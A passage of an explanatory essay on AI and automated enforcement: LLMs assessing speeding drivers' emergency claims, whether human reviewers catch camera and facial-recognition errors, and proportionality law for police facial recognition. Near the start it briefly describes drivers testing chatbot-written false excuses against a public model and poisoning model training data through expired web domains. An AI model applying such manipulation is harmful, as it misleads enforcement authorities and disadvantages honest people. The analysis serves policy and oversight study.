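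The scale of enforcement makes it a serious problem if a model cannot reliably tell true claims of an emergency from false ones. Suppose that out of 100,000 speeding drivers, 50 had a real emergency and say so, and another 2,000 make one up. A model that judges only the text accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. It cancels 45 fines correctly and 600 wrongly, so only 7% of the claims it accepts are true. Now suppose that the model also checks hospital and emergency records, and that this reduces the share of false claims it accepts to 1%. It then cancels 45 fines correctly and 20 wrongly, so 69% of the claims it accepts are true. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why access to records could matter more than a model that is better at judging the text.

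LLMs have also made good excuses easy to write. A driver can ask a chatbot for a convincing account of an emergency, with plausible times and symptoms, and can test drafts if the authority uses a model that is also available to the public. If each false draft had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 drafts would pass 64% of the time. Random variation between a model's answers, which is unfair to honest drivers, therefore helps dishonest ones. A company whose business is contesting fines could also afford to plant false material in the data from which models learn. The Harvard speaker described research by Google in which this took as little as $60, spent on expired web domains.

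An authority would do better to ask for details that are difficult to invent and easy to confirm, such as the time of the emergency call, than to reject accounts that look too polished. People who write poorly benefit most from a chatbot's help, and their accounts may be true even if a chatbot wrote them. The Dutch authority was already worried that these people would struggle to object. An authority would also need to penalise lying, as courts do.

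A useful test would use old cases in which a driver claimed an emergency and records later showed whether it was real. Researchers would give the model only the driver's first written account, then measure how often it accepted false claims, how often it rejected true ones, and whether it requested the record that settled the case. This would test how well the model checks claims and, in part, how well it obtains evidence, neither of which current tests cover.

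### Which parts of the hospital drive could a model handle?

Until the driver objects, the camera's file contains almost nothing that would help a model recognise an exceptional case. Suppose 1 in 2,000 speeding drivers has a real emergency, and that driving fast towards a hospital at night makes this twenty times as likely. Of every 100 drivers the model flags on that basis, 99 would still be ordinary speeders. A vision model might spot a passenger slumped in the seat if the camera photographs through the windscreen, but most slumped passengers are asleep. Using such clues to send the driver a friendly question would do little harm, but using them to decide who deserves leniency would be riskier, because models can interpret the same kind of scene differently depending on where it happens. DiSorbo and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs given written descriptions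 of home surveillance videos were more likely to recommend calling the police in minority neighbourhoods.

If a driver writes "my passenger couldn't breathe", a current model should easily notice the emergency, and should be able to do this for every letter that arrives. A rule that sends any letter mentioning a medical emergency to a person would catch most of the same letters. The model has an advantage over the rule when a driver describes the emergency in unexpected words or mentions it only in passing.

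A model could also work out what information is missing. Given the elements of the defence, it could ask her when she called the ambulance, how long the operator said it would take, whether the passenger carried an adrenaline injector and whether she knew of a nearer clinic. LLMs can easily write such questions, but the experiments on exceptions don't test this, since most of them put one question to the model and record one answer. DiSorbo and colleagues list longer exchanges as a subject for future research. The questions help only if they reach her while she still remembers the answers, and if she replies.

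Checking her account depends mainly on access to records. If the emergency service and the hospital shared theirs, comparing the timestamps would not require AI. An LLM would be useful for messier records, such as a discharge letter that describes the reaction without saying when it began. Without any records, the LLM would have only her word, and the existing evidence gives no reason to trust its guess about whether she is telling the truth.

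The experiments support cautious optimism about AI's ability to do the weighing. The older models were too strict by public standards, but they were most flexible in traffic cases, and modest training brought their judgments closer to people's even on unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 applied a written legal test without a mistake. A current model given the text of the defence and a complete, verified file could probably give a sensible opinion on whether the speeding was proportionate. How often that opinion would match a court's verdict is unknown, and the rate could well differ between speeding on a quiet dual carriageway and speeding outside a school.

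## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments often answer concerns about automated enforcement by promising that a person checks each result before a penalty goes out. This check helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. In experiments and in several police cases, people have accepted bad advice from a computer or rejected good advice. But reviewers of camera images reject most of what the software flags. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the reviewer can see the right answer in the file.

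### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and manuals that give people a role in checking government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion; for example, some manuals for American risk scores remind judges that they may depart from the score. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". A Washington State law, for example, requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition.

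Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Many of these laws also let people request human intervention afterwards, but this helps only those who know they have the right and can use it, as with the Dutch parking objections.

Letting people override an algorithm does little good if they can't tell good advice from bad. Green cites experiments in which people discounted accurate predictions, relied on inaccurate ones, and usually made the wrong choice about when to depart from the algorithm. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tend to be harsher towards black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

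None of the seven policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information, and be free to disagree with the output. In some studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong advice more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output don't eliminate automation bias either.

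Green also objects that human oversight gives false assurance. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless unless it can change a sentence, in which case it raises all the court's original worries.

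Human oversight also shifts blame from the system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators should have checked the match, but their superiors had given them a system that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

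Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show in a written report that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Developers would test the oversight first on laypeople and then on the officials who would do the overseeing. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before adoption.

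How much people are involved would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most low-discretion decisions by itself. People would decide alone if the algorithm was untrustworthy and the decision needed a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, an agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions. A speeding fine is hard to place in this scheme because measuring the speed takes almost no discretion, while judging whether an emergency excused it takes a lot. An agency could still test the two parts separately.

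His demand for evidence is reasonable, but his conclusion that people can't do the job is too broad when applied to cameras, because much of his evidence is about predictions. A judge with a risk score has to guess what a defendant will do in the next two years, and the file doesn't contain the answer. Agencies also adopt such scores because they expect them to predict better than people, yet they ask people to correct them. A reviewer looking at a photograph, by contrast, can often see that what the system flagged as a phone is a wallet.

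### Advice that people follow selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by showing people a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, although automation bias should have made them follow it more.

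A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, with no significant difference between the two. This tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs is called *selective adherence*. The 2023 version of the study added an experiment with Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and found neither effect. Selective adherence therefore seems to be a real risk, but not for every group of officials at every time.

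A reviewer with this tendency might give a well-dressed driver the benefit of the doubt when the phone in the image is blurred, but fine a scruffy driver. Blurring drivers' faces would reduce the problem for cameras that detect phone use, with little downside, but it can't work for facial recognition.

A larger experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university, tested whether professionals would resist an AI that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would work or repay.

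Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its model could lead them to discriminate.

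Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant an overall grade two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI still changed who got picked. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared, but bias over nationality remained.

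The experiment may understate how much professionals care about discrimination, since it paid them for picking good performers and not for being fair. But many real jobs have similar incentives. The 13 participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. For gender, at least, removing the bias from the model worked better than warning people about it.

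Evidence about police officers checking face matches is older and thinner. Green cites a study by Fussey and Murray of live facial recognition in London, in which officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. If 20 out of 100 matches were right, they would have believed 60. The Metropolitan Police's current system appears to be far more accurate, since at most about 1% of alerts were false in the year covered by its latest report. An officer who believed every alert that year would nearly always have been right, but would have missed the ten false ones.

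### Why mistakes get through

Automation bias can lead reviewers to act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because no alert appeared. Camera reviewers can normally make only the first kind of error, since they see just what the AI has flagged.

The case of Angela Lipps shows how much damage a false match can do when nobody checks it properly. Police arrested her on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that a facial recognition program had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

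The software had given the investigators a name by comparing faces with billions of photographs from the internet. It is unclear how much they checked before obtaining a warrant. They could have asked where Lipps was when the fraud took place, and she had proof that she was in Tennessee. The software's manufacturer says that trained police must corroborate a match independently. West Fargo's police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI.

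Automation bias is a plausible explanation, and Vagle argues that AI tools encourage officers to rely on the output instead of their own judgement. The partner agency's role also suggests a more ordinary problem, because each force could assume the other had done the checking. Several officials must have handled the case between the warrant and the extradition, and adding another would not have helped unless it was someone's job to find out where she had been.

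Rare errors are hard to catch, even for conscientious people. If 2 in every 1,000 speed readings are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and may go for weeks without seeing a mistake. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes a crash in the United States involving a car that had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it. First-stage reviewers in Victoria, by contrast, reject about 95% of the images they check, so they have good reason to expect the next one to be wrong too. The police at the end of the process see mostly good cases, which makes their job less demanding but also makes it easier to stop looking.

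The time reviewers have also matters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) summarises earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have made people rely too much on automated advice. Giving reviewers more time need not be expensive. Queensland's contractor checked 2.7 million images in 2024. Spending three seconds on each would take 2,250 hours, little more than one full-time job, and spending 30 seconds would take 22,500 hours, or about 13 full-time jobs, for a programme that issued 114,000 fines.

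Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if they lack the information they need to spot a mistake. In 2024, cameras on New York buses wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, although a person reviewed every ticket. The transport authority said the cameras were not properly programmed for their routes (Alaniz, *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets*, 2024). On one route they misidentified parked cars, and on another they issued tickets before full enforcement had begun.

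Nearly 900 of the vehicles were legally parked, and many of their owners received photographs that showed it. The reviewers of those tickets probably could have caught the error if they knew the parking rules for that stretch of street. The reviewers on the other route needed to know the date enforcement started, which a photograph of a car in a bus lane would not show. The bus authority could have given them a list of active routes or, better still, had the software reject tickets from inactive ones. A reviewer might also have become suspicious when one location produced an unusual number of tickets, but only if she saw those tickets together.

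In criminal investigations, a colleague may have the information a reviewer lacks. Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, drew on interviews with German police and found that investigators often don't understand the technical systems well enough to judge the results, while the data analysts who do understand them may not know enough about the case. They also found that responsibility was often unclear. They suggest creating jobs that combine both kinds of expertise, which might work for a serious fraud inquiry but would cost far too much for a parking fine.

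Finally, reviewers often have an incentive to confirm. This may help explain why American judges override recommendations to release more readily than recommendations to detain. If a released defendant commits a crime, people can blame the judge, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Similarly, an officer who dismisses a correct facial recognition alert may let a wanted man walk away, whereas most people stopped by mistake will go home after a few minutes. A parking reviewer has less at stake, but cancelling a fine may require an explanation, while confirming it takes one click.

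Some reviewers have little real power to cancel anything. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, questions common assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Accountability can make reviewers more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. A reviewer who learned about every successful objection to a fine she had approved would have more reason to look carefully at the next photograph.

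### What camera reviewers reject

Camera programmes provide the best evidence that people do catch many false detections. The table adds leaked figures from Greece to the Australian ones.

| Programme | Detections that people checked | Upheld | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, phones and seatbelts | 147 per 1,000 vehicles | 6 | 96% |
| Queensland, 2024 | 2.7 million | 114,000 | 96% |
| Greece, April and May 2026 | 5,500 | 400 | 93% |
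| Greece, without the rejected speeding cases | 1,700 | 400 | 76% |

The Greek figures come from a trial of eight AI cameras around Athens. According to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, the cameras produced about 13,000 detections in two months, of which officers managed to review 5,500. They rejected 3,800 speeding cases because the cameras had calculated average speeds, a method Greek law does not provide for. Those rejections don't measure how well the software or the officers judge a picture.

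In the other 1,300 rejections, the software had mistaken dark objects for phones, flagged drivers who were vaping or changing gear, missed seatbelts against dark shirts, or reported unbelted passengers in empty seats. An officer could easily correct the last mistake by looking at the passenger seat. Carscoops describes automated notices for empty seats but does not make clear whether any of them became a final fine.

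One driver's complaint about a seatbelt fine was harder to resolve. He told Greek media that he was wearing his belt when a camera photographed him on Syngrou Avenue. The newspaper Ta Nea reports that he faced a €350 fine and the loss of his licence for a month, although he said two-thirds of the picture was dark. If he is right about the picture, whoever approved the fine should have rejected the picture as inadequate evidence or watched the video. Police sources told the newspaper that it was not unusual for the traffic police to check the video and find that it did not confirm the offence.

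The Greek government gives a more favourable account. It says that the authorities confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May, that drivers objected to 420, and that officials accepted 52 of the objections. These figures are hard to reconcile with the leaked ones, which show only 400 valid cases over much of the same period. Officials accepted most of the 52 objections because of medical emergencies, which reviewers could seldom have seen in the photographs.

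A high rejection rate also doesn't show that the remaining fines are correct. Suppose 6 of Victoria's 147 flagged images show real offences and 141 don't. A reviewer who recognises all the real ones and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would approve about 7.4 images, of which 1.4, or 19%, would be wrong. A second reviewer who made mistakes at the same rate, but independently, would remove almost all of the wrong approvals. But if the second reviewer also accepted half of them, about 10% of the approved cases would still be wrong. Reviewers are quite likely to make the same mistake when a wallet really does look like a phone.

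The rejection rate also depends on the software's settings. An agency that wants to miss as few phones as possible can set the software to flag anything roughly rectangular and leave the sorting to people. The rejection rate would then go up even if the reviewers were no more careful than before.

### When people know something the algorithm doesn't

The best evidence for human oversight outside camera enforcement comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who receive reports of child abuse or neglect see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. They then decide whether to open an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score it displayed was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

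One likely reason is that the staff had information the score left out, especially what the caller had just told them. A score based on old records might look alarming when the caller was describing a minor problem. Green accepts that the staff corrected many errors, but cites other work in which an algorithm's wrong advice made experts' judgements worse. The two findings are compatible, because an expert who has only the algorithm's data has little to check its advice against.

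By the same reasoning, an officer beside the delivery driver's van is more likely to catch a mistake than a colleague at a desk, but the desk reviewer could do as well if the driver's explanation and receipt arrived before the decision.

Recent interviews suggest that some police are already sceptical of software. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators at a British agency about current tools and an AI system they might use. One complained that existing tools produced many false positives and considered manual analysis more effective. Another would accept a slower system if it was more accurate. Participants also wanted people to validate the output. But these are opinions about a future system, and people who intend to check every result may still stop after a long run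 of correct ones.

### How to test a reviewer

Agencies could measure how many errors their reviewers catch by mixing images with known errors into the ordinary work, such as a wallet labelled as a phone or a correct plate with the wrong car. The system would have to remove these test images before any notices went out. Queensland's revenue office reviewed 137,000 images in 2024. If one in every 500 were a test, it would have 274 results in a year, enough to measure a detection rate of around 90% to within about four percentage points.

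The frequency of planted errors can affect how well reviewers do on the test. Queensland's office already rejects about 17% of the cases it sees, so reviewers would hardly notice a few more. But if a speed camera makes one mistake in 1,000 readings and the agency plants an error in one case in 20, reviewers will soon learn to expect errors and will do better on the test than they normally do.

Agencies should also record the *override rate*, the share of detections that reviewers reject, and the *accuracy of overrides*, the share of those rejections that are right. Neither measure is enough alone. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 detections, 100 of which are wrong.

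| Reviewer's habit | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct detections cancelled | Overrides that were right | Wrong fines left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90 of 900 |
| Rejects clear errors | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 of 900 |
| Rejects whenever in doubt | 300 | 95 | 205 | 32% | 5 of 700 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, although one is useless and the other is good. Green points out that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight, and the random reviewer would meet that standard. The third reviewer is usually wrong when she rejects a detection, yet she leaves the fewest innocent people with fines. An agency might reasonably prefer her if it thinks one wrongful fine is much worse than several missed offences, but it should make that choice openly and tell the reviewers.

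An agency could measure how much the AI influences its reviewers by showing the same images to another group without the AI's label and asking what they see. If 5% of people report a phone in an unlabelled picture and 30% do so when the software has marked it "phone", the label is strongly influencing what people report. Green mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Camera software could easily be set up to require this. Checking overrides separately for different groups of drivers, as Green recommends for race, would help reveal selective adherence.

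All of these measures need a correct answer, which is easy to supply for an image that the researchers staged with a wallet but much harder when a reviewer has to protect people's rights as well as check facts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring software as an example. A developer may define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and a judge's intuition, so a reviewer could satisfy one and fail the other. For emergencies, an agency could ask several experienced judges to decide each test case and use only the cases they agreed on. The harder cases, where they disagreed, would still be useful for training.

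Test cases should therefore include people with good excuses, such as the woman driving her passenger to hospital. One version of her file could contain only the photograph, a second could add her written explanation, and a third could also include the ambulance and hospital records. If reviewers fine her on the first version but not on the third, the agency needs to get them the records, because more training in examining photographs wouldn't have helped her.

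## Can a machine judge that a police intrusion is necessary?

When the police intrude on people's private lives, they must justify it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, allows a public authority to interfere with private life only if doing so is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as preventing crime. English judges have held that scanning the faces of a crowd interferes with private life, even if the software deletes nearly all the data within moments.

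### Four steps, and what each one needs

Judges usually test necessity and proportionality together, in four steps. The police must have a *legitimate aim*. The measure must be *suitable*, meaning likely to help achieve that aim. There must not be a *less intrusive means* that would work about as well. There must be a *fair balance* between what the measure achieves and the harm it does to the people it affects. A measure has to pass all four steps, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

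Suppose the police are looking for a man suspected of a stabbing and have information that he changes trains at a certain station on weekday mornings. They are thinking of putting a facial recognition camera at the exit.

| Step | Facts the police need | Value judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What he is suspected of, and on what evidence | Whether the aim is important enough |
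| Suitability | How likely he is to pass, and how good their photograph is | How likely success has to be |
| No less intrusive means | Whether officers could find him at home or at work | How much extra cost or delay to accept for the sake of privacy |
| Fair balance | How many people the camera will scan, and how often it is wrong | Whether catching him is worth scanning them |

Software could help with most of the middle column, for example by estimating how many commuters use the exit. The third step is harder because, like the hospital drive, it depends on what would have happened otherwise. No data about the station can determine how many commuters the police may scan to catch one man.

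Some laws go further and require *strict necessity*, which means an authority must show that no less intrusive means would achieve the aim. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 applies this standard to police who process biometric data without consent, and the EU's AI Act applies it to live facial recognition.

### Where to put the camera and whom to look for

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes in detail the Metropolitan Police's current policy on live facial recognition. The policy allows its use in three situations: at small hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. An authorising officer then has to decide whether the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do,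 and whether the overall balance is fair. If a less intrusive method would do, the officer should refuse.

At this point nobody has walked past the camera, so the officer has no match scores to consider but can look at earlier results. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, leading to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, which is decent evidence of suitability but doesn't settle the third step. If officers could have caught 150 of the 173 by visiting their last known addresses, the cameras added only 23 arrests, or about one for every 20,000 people.

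Results can also count against a deployment. Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the technology, claims that trials by the British Transport Police checked over half a million faces and produced only one alert, which was wrong. If so, the police would struggle to show that repeating those trials unchanged was suitable.

The watchlist needs its own justification, because the police will search for the face of every person on it. Across 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average list had 15,537 names. Only about 0.06% of them, or roughly nine per deployment, led to a positive identification.

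A longer list also means more false alerts for people who aren't on it. The National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software in 2023 at a match threshold of 0.6. About one innocent passer-by in 60,000 triggered a false alert when the list had 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. The 130 deployments scanned about 13,000 faces each. At those rates, the shorter list would produce roughly one false alert every five deployments, and the longer list about two per deployment. The force has since raised its threshold, and false alerts on the street are now much rarer than this.

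### What a match score can justify

Setting the threshold means trading missed suspects against false alerts, which is partly a decision about fair balance. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the manufacturer generally suggests the value, although most systems let the police change it. The manufacturer may therefore be proposing how much error the public should tolerate.

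In July 2024, the Metropolitan Police raised the score needed to trigger an alert from 0.6 to 0.64 in two steps. From January to early September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was false. These results show that a score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance of a match, since alerts at or above that score were nearly always right.

A facial recognition score measures how alike two faces look. It can help an officer judge whether they have the right person, but not how serious the offence is, whether the warrant is still valid, or whether the police could have found the person another way. Even when the match is correct, an officer still has to decide what to do. At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, 34 alerts led to 11 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. Many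 of the other alerts were for registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, and one helped the police find a missing child.

Under the London policy, an alert should not automatically lead to a stop, and it is not sufficient grounds by itself for an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first, which nobody did properly before the arrest of Angela Lipps. But under the policy officers are also generally expected to speak to the person, so an alert will usually lead to some kind of encounter.

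### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with the youth anti-violence group Street Fathers, near London Bridge station. Facial recognition software had mistakenly matched him to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They still questioned him and made him prove his identity, and when he declined to give his fingerprints they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. Holgate and Farbey record that this allowed the police to confirm who he was, and that the police let the matter drop after checking the national police computer for information about his brother. Thompson, however, says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment on the Met police’s use of live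 facial* that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, says the stop lasted 30 minutes.

The software's mistake is easy to understand, because brothers often look alike. A higher threshold might have prevented the alert, but Thompson's score isn't public. Whether the stop was necessary is a separate question. Speaking to him was probably reasonable, given the warrant, but every later demand needed a fresh justification, and each answer he gave should have made the next demand harder to justify. The match score would have stayed the same whatever he said or showed the officers.

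No court has ruled on whether the stop was lawful. Thompson's original claim covered the stop, but the police paid him to settle that part. By then they had replaced their policy, and the case continued as a challenge to the new one.

### Bridges and the discretion of officers

A measure must be "in accordance with the law" before its necessity matters. This means people must be able to find the rules, and the rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The outcomes of both main English cases on live facial recognition depended on this requirement.

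Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in Cardiff. In December 2017 a van scanned shoppers on Queen Street for one suspected serious offender, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, who were in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The second deployment, in March 2018, covered the entrance to a defence exhibition that had previously attracted disorder.

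Bridges lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. One watchlist category consisted of people about whom the police wanted intelligence, and the policies set no criteria for choosing a place. Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, adds that the force had neither properly assessed the effects on data protection nor complied with its duty to consider equality.

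Yet the judges rejected the claim that scanning Bridges was disproportionate. He was not on a watchlist and the police did not stop him, so the effect on him was negligible. They held that this effect did not carry more weight because thousands of other people were in the same position. In their view, striking the balance required judgement and could not be done by multiplication.

This is understandable when a court is deciding whether the police violated one man's rights, but it seems a poor way to decide whether to deploy the cameras. Scanning millions of people could make them reluctant to attend a protest, even if a brief scan of one shopper may not matter much. The London policy is more sensible because officers must treat a deployment as harder to justify the more people it affects.

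### Thompson and Carlo

Thompson brought his case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the London policy still let officers put the cameras almost anywhere busy. Their expert, Martin Utley, looked at roads and paths and calculated that 62% of London lay in a crime hotspot or on the way to one. The police estimated that they could physically deploy cameras in hotspots covering 7.6% of London.

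On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey, sitting as a Divisional Court of the High Court, dismissed the claim. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They held that the London policy, unlike the South Wales rules, limits why the police may use the cameras, whom they may look for and where. The compulsory assessment of proportionality is a further limit. The claimants said that it merely told officers to obey the law, but the judges disagreed, pointing to its practical guidance on places such as clinics, schools and places of worship.

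The claimants accepted that the police may use facial recognition in principle and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court's Decision* (2026) explains that legality comes before proportionality. The ruling therefore means the police have adequate rules for judging necessity, but it does not settle whether they judged it correctly on any particular day. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

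People wanted by the courts can be put on a hotspot watchlist even if they have no connection with the area. The judges said that if a list can locate some people, adding these names intrudes no more on innocent passers-by. That is hard to accept, because the laboratory figures in the same judgment suggest that longer lists produce more false alerts: ten times as many names produced about ten times as many. The extra risk is small at today's threshold, but officers stopped Thompson by mistake because his brother was on the list for a court warrant.

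Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal. The police plan to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* welcomes the government's commitment to put a legal framework before Parliament but objects to its plan for a fivefold increase in facial recognition.

### Outside permission under the EU AI Act

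Police in the EU face much tighter limits. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned them from using real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. The third is to look for a suspect or offender in a crime that is on the Act's list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even these uses are banned unless the member state has passed a law allowing them.

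The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are targeting, and they must limit when, where and on whom they use it. They must weigh the harm of not using it against the consequences for everyone affected. They must also complete an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights and register the system. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone.

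A court or an independent authority has to authorise each use in advance, after a reasoned request. It may agree only if it is satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In London, by contrast, the authorising officer works for the force that wants to use the cameras.

In an urgent case the police can start first, but they must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If someone abducts a child at 6 p.m. and the police switch on cameras at a station at 6.20, they have until 6.20 the next evening to ask. If the judge refuses, they must end the surveillance at once and delete the data and the results. This is a reasonable compromise when the police have little time, though deleting the data can't undo a wrongful stop, and the police will be defending a choice they have already made when they go to the judge.

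Thompson's brother might have been a permissible target under these rules, because the Act's list includes grievous bodily injury. Most people on a typical London watchlist probably would not be. The watchlist's hotspot offences include theft, criminal damage and bail offences, and a judge could hardly examine the need to find each of 15,000 people.

### Questions or a score?

Giving officials a fixed structure can make these judgements more consistent. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out one developed for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The framework is for intelligence agencies and police forces that use automated tools to analyse data they have already collected. It consists of questions about six factors: the datasets, the results, human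 inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timelines and resources.

If the police searched last week's station CCTV for the stabbing suspect, such questions might cover how many other travellers the footage shows, how often the software picks out the wrong man, whether a person looks at every result, and how soon the police will delete the rest of the footage. The questions differ by stage, from collecting the data to using the tool. Live facial recognition fits the framework less neatly because it collects and analyses faces at the same moment.

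The framework supplements the existing authorisation process. Janjeva and colleagues also point out two effects that a case-by-case assessment can miss. Several connected systems may together intrude far more than any of them alone, and a tool that intrudes more at first may reduce intrusion later, for instance if a better search meant that staff opened fewer innocent people's files. The work is based on legal research and on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, so it is a good guide to what practitioners consider relevant but weak evidence that the framework's questions improve their decisions.

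Combining the answers into a single score can hide a failure at one step, although it would let a busy officer compare deployments at a glance. Suppose software gives the station camera 9 out of 10 for its aim, 9 for suitability and 7 for balance. It gives only 2 for the lack of alternatives, because the police already know where the man lives. The average is 6.75. If the pass mark is 6, the software would approve the deployment, even though officers could knock on his door instead.

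Requiring a minimum score at every step would fix that problem, but somebody would still have to set the minimum and decide whether scanning 13,000 people for a moment is worse than following one man for a week. Writing those choices into software makes them look like measurements. Officers can judge better from separate answers, with the weak one clearly visible, than from a total.

### When the number becomes the test

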